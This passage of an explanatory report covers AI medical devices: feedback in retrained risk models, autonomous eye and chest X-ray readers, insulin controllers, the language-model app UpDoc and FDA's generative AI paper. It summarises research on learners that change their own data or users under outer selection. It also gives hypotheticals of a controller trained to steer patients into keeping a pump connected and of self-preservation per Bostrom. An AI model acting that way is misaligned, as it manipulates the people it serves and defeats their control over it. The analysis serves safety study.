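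In the hospital example, the estimates can settle or keep alternating, depending on how doctors respond to them. Suppose doctors increase treatment gradually as the estimated risk r rises, so that the share of patients who deteriorate is 0.40 − 0.5r. With squared error as the loss, the theorem requires the response, here 0.5, to be less than 1. Successive versions estimate 40, 20, 30, 25 and 27.5 percent, and settle at about 26.7. With the fixed alert threshold, treatment starts or stops suddenly when the estimate crosses 30 percent. This response is too abrupt for the theorem to apply, and the estimates alternate between 40 and 20 percent forever.

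Doctors can still misread a stable model's estimate. An estimate of 26.7 percent correctly predicts what happens when doctors respond to it, but a doctor who takes it as the risk without treatment will be too optimistic. The theorem is also of limited use in medicine, because a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. Retraining might still stabilize most image and prediction models, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

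### When training rewards changing the data

In these examples, the model changes the data by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system has an incentive to change its data. Ordinary retraining gives little incentive, because each round fits the model to existing data and treats that data as fixed. The incentive can appear when a second process compares models after they have had time to affect their surroundings and keeps the ones that perform best.

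In one test, the researchers let a simulated learner accept a small loss now to make its next step more rewarding. They had set it up to value only immediate reward, so it should have refused. When they added an outer process that copied the more successful learners and replaced the less successful ones, some learners began to accept the loss. A standard reinforcement learning method also failed the test in some runs. In a second simulation, of a service that recommends content, strong versions of the outer process improved their results partly by changing the users. Moving learners between copies of the environment removed much of the incentive, because a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had made. The environments were small and artificial, so the results show that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs in products.

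A medical example could look like routine product testing. Suppose 80 of 100 patients in some group would deteriorate without treatment, and early treatment would reduce this to 50. A maker tries two versions of a program in different hospitals for a few months, then keeps the one whose risk estimates were more accurate. One version alerts doctors to this group, so the patients are treated early, and the other doesn't. The best single risk estimate for the treated patients is 50 percent, with an average squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the untreated patients it is 80 percent, with an error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The maker would keep the version that let more patients deteriorate, because their outcomes were easier to predict. This could happen without either version planning it. The maker would avoid it by choosing between versions based on how patients fared.

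### Who decides what a device learns

To direct its own learning, a program would have to change during use and have some control over what it learned from. There is good evidence that devices under codes QIH and QKB, and devices authorized up to November 2024, do not change during use. The evidence is weaker for newer devices under other codes. No known authorized device chooses what it learns from. In the Fibresolve update, the developers retrained the software under a plan that set the tests in advance.

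A change plan could let software start retraining automatically, for example whenever 10,000 new scans have arrived. The device's maker would still have chosen the data, the loss and the tests, and FDA would have reviewed them. The deterioration program instead affects what its next version learns, because its alerts alter the records used for training, but it doesn't select alerts for that purpose.

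This makes it unlikely that a current device that is harmless at release will become dangerous by directing its own learning. Other scenarios don't require a model to learn after release, because a locked model can still plan.

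## Devices that act without a clinician's decision

With most of the devices described so far, a clinician sees the output before anything happens to the patient, but a few products act without this review. Some programs read an image and issue the result themselves, so a patient can go home with a normal report that no specialist has checked. Automated insulin controllers act directly on the patient's body by setting how much insulin a pump delivers every few minutes. The image programs act without a clinician but show no sign of planning, while some insulin controllers do plan.

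### Diagnosing diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report that fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye exams, although treatment works best when it starts early. The software they tested, IDx-DR, lets a primary care office do the exam. FDA granted the De Novo request for IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorized in any field of medicine. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

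A member of the office staff takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's server. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough and prompts for new ones if they aren't. Separate detectors then look for typical signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another machine-learning algorithm combines their outputs into one result. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the result is either more than mild retinopathy, with a recommendation to refer the patient to an eye care professional, or negative, with a recommendation to screen again in 12 months.

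The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in 2017. The camera operators were existing staff who had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. IDx, as the company was then called, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and blocked the company's access to it until the data were final. After the software gave its result, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each patient's retinas, and a scan measured their thickness. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the software's result.

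In the trial, 819 patients had both a software result and an expert grade. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, and correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the other 621. Sensitivity was 87.2 percent, as estimated by the trial's statistical model. Specificity was 90.7 percent after a correction for the extra high-risk patients the trial had deliberately recruited.

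Both figures exceeded their targets of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. The evidence on sensitivity is a little weaker than that suggests, because its 95 percent confidence interval, 81.8 to 91.2 percent, extends below the target, and the formal test only had to rule out values below 75 percent. If the software had been wrong about all of the 40 other patients who had no complete expert grade, sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

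Most of the missed cases were less severe. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 47 of 51 when the thickness scans were also used to identify it. An almost identical version had reached 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the more demanding reference pictures, the novice photographers and a less selective choice of patients. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly had sensitivities of only 33 to 73 percent on the same grading scale. For patients who would otherwise have skipped the examination, the alternative to the software is no test.

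### Who acts on the result

After a positive result, an eye care professional examines the patient and decides on treatment. A false positive therefore leads to an unnecessary appointment, but not by itself to an injection or laser surgery. The software has much more influence when its result is negative. A radiologist still reads a scan that a stroke-alert program hasn't flagged, but after a negative result from IDx-DR, it might be a year before anyone looks at the patient's retinas. In ordinary practice, the 25 patients missed in the trial would have gone home with advice to come back in 12 months.

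Under the device's label, physicians should review the results and advise patients about referrals, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. A primary care doctor can do that without being able to interpret the photographs, so this review is a weak check on the software's accuracy. The label's instructions also include retesting or referring any patient for whom the software gives no result, which is sensible because whatever obscured the image may itself be a sign of disease. In the trial, 10 of the 33 patients with insufficient image quality had more than mild retinopathy.

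When a test for one disease replaces an examination, it can also miss other conditions the examiner might have noticed. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. FDA authorized the software only for diabetic eye disease, and its label warns that it doesn't screen for glaucoma, so these results were not errors.

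*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes IDx-DR as being used to screen for patients who need a specialist, rather than to make a final diagnosis. In its contracts, the manufacturer accepts liability for the result in place of the clinicians, an arrangement the article calls exceptional. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system.

Several similar products have followed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one of them, AEYE-DS, in three studies with more than 1,200 patients. Digital Diagnostics has developed a version that uses a handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that this camera takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina, which makes the equipment cheaper but gives the software less image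 data to analyze.

FDA's definition of IDx-DR's device type includes the words "adaptive algorithm", but this is poor evidence that the device learns from its patients. "Adaptive" probably refers to how engineers develop the algorithm. The trial version was locked, and the summary describes improvements that the company would make itself, under a protocol specifying which changes need a new submission.

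### Normal images that no radiologist reads

In Europe, some radiology software can close a case in a similar way. The Lithuanian company Oxipit, part of the Swedish imaging company Sectra since April 2026 (Sectra, *Oxipit*), obtained a CE certificate in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* explains that ChestLink issues a final report only when it is highly confident that the X-ray shows nothing abnormal, and otherwise leaves the report to the hospital's radiologist. The company says it automates only normal reports because radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, and because they use the patient's history while the program has only the image.

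The threshold has to be set very cautiously, which limits how much work the program can save. Oxipit (2022) cites a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8 percent and a specificity of 36.4 percent. If 8,000 of every 10,000 X-rays are normal, in line with the company's estimate of up to 80 percent in primary care, then at those rates ChestLink would report 2,912 of the normal X-rays by itself, along with four of the 2,000 abnormal ones. Radiologists would read the other 7,084. The automated share, about 29 percent, matches Oxipit's claim that ChestLink can automate up to 30 percent of the daily work. According to the company, none of the findings missed in the Finnish study was critical.

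Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes how a hospital introduces ChestLink. The hospital first runs it on old X-rays to see what share it could automate. ChestLink then drafts reports that radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff check, and it reports alone only after this stage. The company's chief executive said that the pilot installations, which processed more than 500,000 images, had "zero clinically relevant errors". That claim depends on who decides which errors are relevant, and it covers a period when people were still checking the reports.

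*Autonomous Radiology AI*, by the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health, confirms that ChestLink has a valid declaration of conformity, the document behind its CE mark. The consultancy would prefer the term "partial autonomy", which is more accurate because ChestLink hands most cases to a person. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas uses the program for preventive checkups, so that healthy people can leave soon after the X-ray. Many radiologists remain unconvinced by full autonomy. In an informal poll that RSNA, a radiology society, ran in connection with a debate at its 2025 meeting, 68.4 percent of respondents thought AI was not ready to interpret chest X-rays entirely by itself.

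Breast screening followed in September 2026. Screening programmes in Europe have two people read every mammogram, although about 97 percent are normal. Vara, a company in Berlin, announced in a press release (2026) that it had received a CE certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. When the software classifies an examination as clearly normal, it can report the result without any radiologist reading the examination. Every other examination goes to at least one radiologist. The certificate covers organised screening of the general population. It excludes women with symptoms and other diagnostic work (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

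Vara credits the certificate largely to a second system, ATMON, which monitors the first. ATMON sets the operating point at each site and tracks changes in the mammography equipment and in daily performance. According to a longer account by Vara, it also tracks cancer detection rates and recall rates, meaning how often women return for further tests. If these measures move outside set limits, ATMON switches the site back to full reading by radiologists. People therefore oversee the software's performance at each site instead of checking each normal result.

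This kind of monitoring can catch a sudden fault more easily than a small rise in missed cancers. Suppose a site screens 10,000 women a year and normally finds 60 cancers. That number would typically vary by about eight, the square root of 60, through chance alone. If the software began to miss five more cancers a year, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance, and the women might learn of their cancers only from symptoms or at their next screening. If an equipment change caused the misses, tracking such changes could reveal the cause sooner.

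Constantin also points out that the company's main study, which covered 461,818 women, tested a different way of using the software. The study's results don't directly measure what happens when nobody reads the normal mammograms. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous triage immediately, and says national guidelines will govern any rollout.

### How a controller can plan an insulin dose

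People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or use a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over the years and can become an emergency within days. Too much can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program called the controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. A doctor prescribes the system and the patient may enter meals, but nobody approves each dose.

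A controller can use model predictive control, a method from engineering. It uses a mathematical model of how insulin affects glucose to forecast glucose levels for several candidate doses. It then scores each forecast and delivers the dose with the best score. A few minutes later, it repeats the process with a new reading.

As an invented example, suppose the forecast without more insulin is 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 110, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The controller uses this cost for a dose of u units:

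cost = (forecast − target)² + 400u² = (180 − 50u − 110)² + 400u²

The first term penalises missing the target. The second penalises large doses, because an overdose is more dangerous than a few minutes of high glucose.

| Dose (units) | Forecast (mg/dL) | Cost of missing the target | Cost of the dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 4,900 | 0 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 2,025 | 100 | 2,125 |
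| 1 | 130 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 1.5 | 105 | 25 | 900 | 925 |

The controller delivers 1 unit. Without the penalty on large doses, it would have chosen 1.5.

If the next reading fits the model, the new forecast is 130 mg/dL. Doses of 0, 0.5 and 1 unit now score 400, 125 and 1,300, and the controller chooses the lowest score, so it adds half a unit. The forecast drops to 105 and it stops dosing. The patient has still received 1.5 units, because the penalty applied to each dose separately, but spreading the insulin out gave the controller time to respond. If the patient had started cycling after the first dose and the forecast had dropped to 115, a next dose of zero would have scored lowest. A controller that had already delivered all 1.5 units could not have taken back the extra half unit.

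Real controllers have to look further ahead, because injected insulin keeps working for hours. They can plan a whole series of doses and minimise the total cost over the forecast period:

J = Σ(Gₖ − target)² + λΣuₖ²

Here Gₖ is the forecast glucose at step k, uₖ is the dose at that step, and λ sets how strongly the controller avoids large doses. The controller delivers only the first dose in the series, then makes a new plan from the next reading.

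The plan can be unsafe if the model is inaccurate. If a unit of insulin actually lowers this patient's glucose by 80 mg/dL, 1.5 units would bring it from 180 to 60, which is dangerously low, instead of the 105 the model predicted. Patients differ a lot in their response to insulin, and each patient's response changes with illness, exercise and age, so a controller needs some way to adjust to the person using it.

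### What the files for Omnipod 5 and iLet show

FDA classifies both the Omnipod 5 algorithm and the iLet Dosing Decision Software as interoperable automated glycemic controllers. They are Class II devices and reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The files that FDA (2025) released for Omnipod 5 and FDA (2023) released for iLet describe how each one operates:

| | Omnipod 5 | iLet |
|---|---|---|
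| Patients | Type 1 diabetes from age 2, type 2 from age 18 | Type 1 diabetes from age 6 |
| What the doses depend on | Current and predicted glucose | Sensor readings every five minutes, and meals that the patient announces |
| Glucose target (mg/dL) | 100 to 150, chosen by the user | 110, 120 or 130 |
| Adjustment to the patient | None described | Starts from body weight, then adapts continually |
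| Limits on insulin | An alert about maximum delivery, with no number given | Background insulin up to 11.5 units an hour, automatic corrections up to 3 units, meal doses up to 24 units |

The public file on Omnipod 5 confirms that the controller forecasts glucose and then increases, decreases or pauses the insulin. The file doesn't mention model predictive control or a cost function. The controller may well plan by comparing several doses, but the forecast is only partial evidence of this, because a simpler program could also forecast glucose and then follow a rule such as "pause the pump if predicted glucose is below 70".

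Even less of iLet's method is public. It runs three controllers in parallel, for background insulin, corrections and meals. The file describes them as turning each glucose reading into a dose and mentions no forecast or comparison of doses. It explains much more clearly how iLet adjusts to the patient. iLet's predicate, Control-IQ, needs settings such as the patient's background insulin rate and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate. iLet needs only body weight and works out the rest from how the patient's glucose responds. For meals, the patient chooses "Usual", "More" or "Less" instead of counting carbohydrates.

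A controller could make this kind of adjustment with a short fixed formula, such as raising the background rate by 0.002 units an hour for each mg/dL by which average overnight glucose exceeded the target. A patient on 0.80 units an hour who averaged 150 mg/dL against a target of 120 would get 0.86 units an hour the next night.

Adjustment can also go wrong if the patient misreports meals. Suppose a teenager announces every lunch as "Less", even ordinary ones. Glucose rises after the ordinary lunches, and the meal controller may learn to give more insulin for "Less". When the teenager eats a small lunch, the dose could be too large.

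iLet's limits provide some protection against such errors, but less than they might seem to. If the controller gave the maximum correction of 3 units every five minutes, the total would be 36 units in an hour. Preventing that depends on how the algorithm accounts for insulin that hasn't acted yet, which the file doesn't describe.

The evidence behind the two clearances also differs. Beta Bionics, which makes iLet, ran a 13-week randomised trial with 440 patients at 16 sites, comparing iLet with the patients' usual care. The 2025 Omnipod 5 clearance added a target of 100 mg/dL, which the maker, Insulet, supported by comparing simulated patients' results at that target with real-world results at 110 mg/dL. A simulation can test many situations that would be unsafe to try on people, but it can miss a danger if the simulated patients respond to insulin more predictably than real ones do.

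### Whether the controllers count as AI

The two files don't show whether either controller is on FDA's AI list, which FDA compiles mainly by searching for AI-related terms. The Omnipod 5 file contains no such term. The iLet file describes "adaptive control algorithms" and "lifelong adaptive learning", but it is unclear whether the search would find those phrases.

FDA cleared iLet 18 months before Jessica Paulsen said that the agency had authorized no adaptive AI-enabled devices. If she was right, FDA either doesn't regard iLet as AI-enabled or doesn't regard its adjustment to the patient as adaptive AI.

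Whether a dosing controller counts as AI matters for a count of AI-enabled devices, but it makes little difference to the comparison with catastrophe scenarios. A controller that compares doses using a few equations written by engineers plans just as much as one that uses a neural network. A list of AI products could therefore leave out some of the medical devices that plan, while including more than a thousand that read or sharpen images.

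### Planning with one variable and one pump

A controller based on model predictive control clearly has the first two of the six properties that catastrophe scenarios assume, while the image programs have neither. The controller's objective concerns the state of the world, because it scores predicted glucose in a person's body, and the controller plans by comparing possible doses.

| Property | Programs that report on images alone | Insulin controllers |
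|---|---|---|
| An objective about the state of the world | None described | Yes, keeping glucose near a target |
| Planning | None described | Yes with model predictive control, over hours |
| A model of the world that includes the system and its overseers | No sign of one | Covers glucose and insulin, and sometimes meals |
| Means of action beyond the task | Issue a result or report | Command one patient's pump |
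| Learning it directs itself | No sign of it | iLet adjusts its dosing, but doesn't choose what to learn from |
| Broad capability | One type of examination | Insulin dosing |

Bostrom's argument about self-preservation shows why the missing properties matter. Suppose a patient takes off the pump for an hour to swim. Glucose will probably rise above the target, so the controller's cost function favours keeping the pump on. But the controller's model has no variable for the patient's decision to swim, so it can't identify disconnection as a problem, and it chooses only among doses, none of which would prevent disconnection. A better search through the same doses wouldn't remove either limitation.

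That conclusion depends on how engineers build the controller. A maker could use reinforcement learning over several months and count every disconnected hour as a failure. Alarms annoy patients, and some might disconnect the pump because of them. Training could then favour dosing that kept glucose a little too high, because this would set off fewer low-glucose alarms and more patients would leave the pump on. The controller would influence its users' behaviour through insulin alone, without any model of what people think. Neither FDA file describes such training.

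Kenton and colleagues' causal test of agency gives a mixed result for iLet. When a patient becomes less sensitive to insulin, iLet changes its stored settings and its dosing, so it adapts to how strongly its actions affect the world, which the bleed detector never does. But if someone mistakenly filled the pump with a drug that raised glucose, iLet would probably respond to each higher reading by delivering more of the drug, up to its limits, whereas a nurse would stop and check the pump.

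A controller is too narrow to resist its user, but it is also too narrow to detect many of its own mistakes. Suppose that in the earlier example, a faulty sensor leads to a forecast of 250 mg/dL when the correct forecast is 100. With candidate doses in steps of half a unit, the best-scoring dose is 2.5 units, which is below iLet's 3-unit limit for automatic corrections. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, that is far more insulin than the patient can safely take. The controller would have followed its objective correctly, but the objective is calculated from the sensor's readings, not the patient's actual glucose. An alert patient who felt unwell could check with a fingerstick, eat some sugar and take off the pump, and the controller could not stop them, but a sleeping patient might not wake in time.

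## Language models in and around regulated devices

Insulin controllers like iLet don't use language. UpDoc, a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes, also calculates insulin doses, but patients can talk to it, and its maker says it uses large language models. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025. If the maker's description fits the cleared version, a regulated medical device now contains the kind of general-purpose model that companies use to build agents.

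### How UpDoc sets a dose

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a web portal for the clinician, an app for the patient and a cloud application with two parts. The Conversation Service, or "UpDoc Agent", talks with the patient by voice or text. The Clinical Service presumably computes the insulin instructions, since the summary places that computation in the cloud application.

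The clinician first enters a treatment plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and instructions for handling symptoms and high or low glucose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin actually taken. The software applies the clinician's rule and tells the patient the next dose, which the patient injects. The clinician can see the records but doesn't approve each dose.

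The company's summary, which FDA (2025) released with the clearance letter, lists several limits. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, a dose can change by at most 20 percent at a time. Increases come three to ten days apart, depending on the insulin. Decreases can be daily, but repeated decreases prompt the clinician to review the case. If the patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

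UpDoc plans less than an insulin controller that compares doses. It applies a rule to past readings, and neither document describes a forecast.

The company did no clinical testing for the clearance. It tested the software and its cybersecurity, and had patients and clinicians try the critical tasks. FDA compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an older dose calculator in which patients enter data by keypad. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces the product to an earlier randomised trial at Stanford of a voice assistant for insulin. The trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before the company first spoke publicly of using large language models, so it is weak evidence about how a version built on them performs.

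UpDoc also has an authorized change plan, which lets the company add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, raise the highest dose that clinicians can set, or add new ways to enter data. (FDA's summary and the company's both refer to six categories of change but list five.) Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same dose. Data from a new source must exactly match what the patient would have entered by hand. Neither summary mentions a language model or what would happen if the company replaced one.

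### Correct arithmetic on a wrong number

Deterministic dosing prevents a language model from inventing a dose. The greater danger is then that the model extracts the wrong facts from the conversation, as Innolitics points out.

Suppose a patient takes 30 units of insulin a day. The clinician's plan raises the dose by 10 percent if the last three morning readings average more than 130 mg/dL, and cuts it by 20 percent after any reading below 70. The first two readings are 150 and 145. On the third morning, the patient says "sixty-five" and the software records 165. The recorded readings average 153, so a correct calculation raises the next dose to 33 units. The patient's glucose is already too low, and the plan would have cut the dose to 24 units if the software had recorded 65.

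The 20 percent limit doesn't help here, because both doses are within it. It also offers limited protection against an error that persists. If a plan allowed a 20 percent increase every three days, five increases would raise a 30-unit dose to about 75 units, unless the clinician had set a lower maximum. The app could catch many such errors by reading each number back to the patient, but the public files don't show whether it does.

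### Whether UpDoc is the first generative device

According to Innolitics, UpDoc issued a press release on June 25, 2026 that presented its product as the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform for real-time care, with language models that speak to patients. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had written that FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI. The timing could explain that disagreement, but in September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that FDA had still not authorized any such device.

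Both statements can be true if they refer to different things. FDA classified the product it cleared as a drug dose calculator. The agency may be counting a device as generative only if the generated content performs the medical function. UpDoc's dose comes from a fixed rule, so the product would not qualify under that definition, even if a language model handles the conversation.

The announcement may also have referred to a different clearance. In June, the consultancy Innolitics could not tell whether it meant the December clearance or a newer one that FDA had not yet published. By August, Innolitics was citing the December clearance as proof that a narrow language-model function can pass 510(k) review. It also repeats press reports from 2024 that UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. That makes it plausible that the version FDA reviewed contained a language model,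 but the public record doesn't name one or give its version or instructions.

The difference in counting is therefore the more likely explanation. It also means that a "first FDA-cleared" claim is not evidence that FDA tested how the language model behaves.

### Products close behind

Several products that use generative AI have a breakthrough designation, which FDA gives to promising devices for serious conditions. The designation gives their makers more contact with reviewers and priority review, but not permission to sell. RecovryAI received it in March 2026 for software that patients use directly. MedTech Dive lists two more designations for software that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report. One product is from Aidoc, and the other is from a subsidiary of the practice group Radiology Partners, whose AI company is Cognita.

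A draft report is harder to check than the flag that today's triage products produce. A flag has two possible values, so a maker can count how often each is wrong, but a draft can omit a finding, invent one or put it on the wrong side of the body. A radiologist who edits a fluent draft may overlook what it leaves out.

Other products can reach patients before authorization. A federal pilot called TEMPO was announced on December 5, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*. Companies in the pilot can ask FDA not to enforce the authorization requirement while they collect data on how patients fare. The pilot covers only care under a new payment model of Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits the pilot to outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises and to devices without potential for serious risk.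 FDA expects the companies to apply for authorization later. Companies may also ask FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review.

In July, the FDA chose Dexcom as the first participant in its digital device pilot, for a program that gives people glucose data and AI-generated guidance (FDA, 2026). Cadence, Limbic and Sondermind followed. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, Cadence's and Limbic's products use generative AI. Cadence's helps clinicians adjust medication for severe high blood pressure, and Limbic's provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

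Such products may have the potential for serious risk. Someone with depression may tell the voice agent about suicidal thoughts, and a poor reply could do harm before a clinician hears of it. FDA suggests that companies report adverse events and new risks periodically, for example every six months. A company would have to check much more often to catch a fault in the first weeks.

### The FDA's discussion paper

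FDA published its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026. The paper has no legal force. According to FDA's page for it, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for reviewing devices before sale fit FDA's existing processes, but that those for monitoring devices afterwards may need new powers. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

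The paper proposes to place each function on a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- **Informational, non-directive:** a risk score for a future heart attack.
- **Informational, action-directing:** a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
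- **Action-taking, supervised:** the software acts, for example by starting a set of clinical orders, while a health professional oversees it.
- **Action-taking, fully autonomous:** the software acts without that oversight.

The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin is high, although both are only information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even when the device acts with the same degree of independence.

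FDA would judge a function by what it does rather than by its wording, so adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make a specific instruction less directive. A chat can start with general facts and drift into telling the patient what to do, so the agency is considering whole conversations rather than single replies. Software that patients use may rank as riskier because patients are less able to spot an error. A program can do harm by failing to send people to care when they need it, and also by sending everyone to the emergency department.

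Lenz compares the grid with the standard method for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A simple formula shows what the grid adds and what it lacks:

expected harm = chance of a wrong output × chance that nobody catches it × severity

If 2 percent of outputs are wrong and a clinician catches nine in ten of those errors, 0.2 percent of outputs reach the patient as errors. Without the clinician, all 2 percent do. The first axis is largely about whether a clinician catches errors, and the second is about severity. Neither measures how often the software is wrong; that has to be measured by testing.

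FDA proposes the grid only for generative AI, but applying it to other products makes the differences between them clearer. The placements below are judgments from the authorization files and from FDA's examples:

| Device | Independence | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion Organs RT (outlines organs) | Informational, non-directive | Radiation could reach healthy tissue if nobody corrects the outline |
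| ContaCT (flags possible strokes) | Informational, action-directing | Severe if clinicians rely on a missing flag, mild if they read every scan as usual |
| UpDoc (tells patients their insulin dose) | Informational, action-directing | Severe, possibly within a day |
| IDx-DR (diagnoses diabetic eye disease) | Between supervised and fully autonomous | Serious but slow, as a missed case may wait a year |
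| iLet (controls an insulin pump) | Action-taking, fully autonomous | Severe within hours |

IDx-DR is hard to place because a doctor reviews the result but usually can't interpret the photographs. UpDoc shares a position with ContaCT, but ContaCT alerts a specialist who can open the scan, while UpDoc gives an instruction to a patient who may simply follow it.

The grid is also an incomplete guide to alignment, because a pocket calculator's formula and a general-purpose language model could occupy the same square if they gave the same kind of dose advice. Covington adds that a function's position on the grid doesn't determine whether it is a medical device or which of the three risk classes it belongs to.

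### Agents and evidence after sale

The paper separately discusses agentic systems, which are software that plans and carries out tasks in several steps or uses outside tools. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an agent that coordinates care, writes notes or contacts patients may fall outside FDA's authority, while one that controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action may fall within it. FDA proposes no separate rules for agents but asks what further checks they need.

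One concern with agents is that small errors accumulate. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish a ten-step task without error only about 82 percent of the time. FDA suggests ten kinds of test, and the one for agents covers whether the software plans within its safety limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for a person before doing something irreversible. This is the first time FDA's approach to AI devices has treated planning as a separate ability to test.

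The tests would apply to the finished product, not to the foundation model alone. FDA compares this testing to the training of doctors, who pass exams and then practise under supervision. After benchmark testing, a maker might run its product silently alongside ordinary care or have clinicians judge its answers on real cases. Only some products would need a prospective clinical study.

A more contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release tests one version, while monitoring covers the versions patients use. Lenz observes that FDA has endorsed similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

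Monitoring can also miss rare but dangerous advice. Suppose a product holds 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000, or ten a month. If independent clinicians review a random 500 conversations, they have about a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. They would do better by choosing conversations that mention warning signs, but only for dangers someone has anticipated.

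The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want developers to bear responsibility for these products. They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is strongest when a clinician sees only a fluent answer and cannot examine the model behind it.

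### Software outside device review

Most language models in medicine are not part of any authorized device. Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note usually counts as administrative software, which the Cures Act excludes from the definition of a device. The note can still affect treatment. If the draft records "no chest pain" when the patient mentioned some, and the doctor signs it, the next clinician may rely on it.

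UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* explains that FDA's newer decision-support policy also leaves out some programs that give clinicians a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no FDA submission because it offered wellness advice. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most generative tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

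Consumer chatbots are outside review too, because their makers don't sell them for a medical purpose, but people still use them for one. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew cited a survey in which nearly a quarter of language-model users had used one for mental health. He also said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers consumer chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

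In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software could renew drugs in that class on its own. Utah can allow this because states regulate the practice of medicine. But FDA's discussion paper lists prescribing as an action-taking function, so the agency could still decide that such software is a device.

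The six properties from the catastrophe scenarios therefore don't determine whether software is regulated as a medical device. A program that measures kidney volume needs authorization, while an assistant that reads patient records, sends messages and books appointments may not, even if it has broad capability, several means of action and some ability to plan.

### A general model under a narrow function

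Two of the six properties, broad capability and a model of the world that includes the system and its overseers, were absent or invisible in the image devices and insulin controllers. A large language model has at least the first. GPT-4 can ask a person about breakfast, and it can also write computer code and discuss law. It could develop the second from its training text, which includes a great deal about AI systems, the companies that build them and how people test them.

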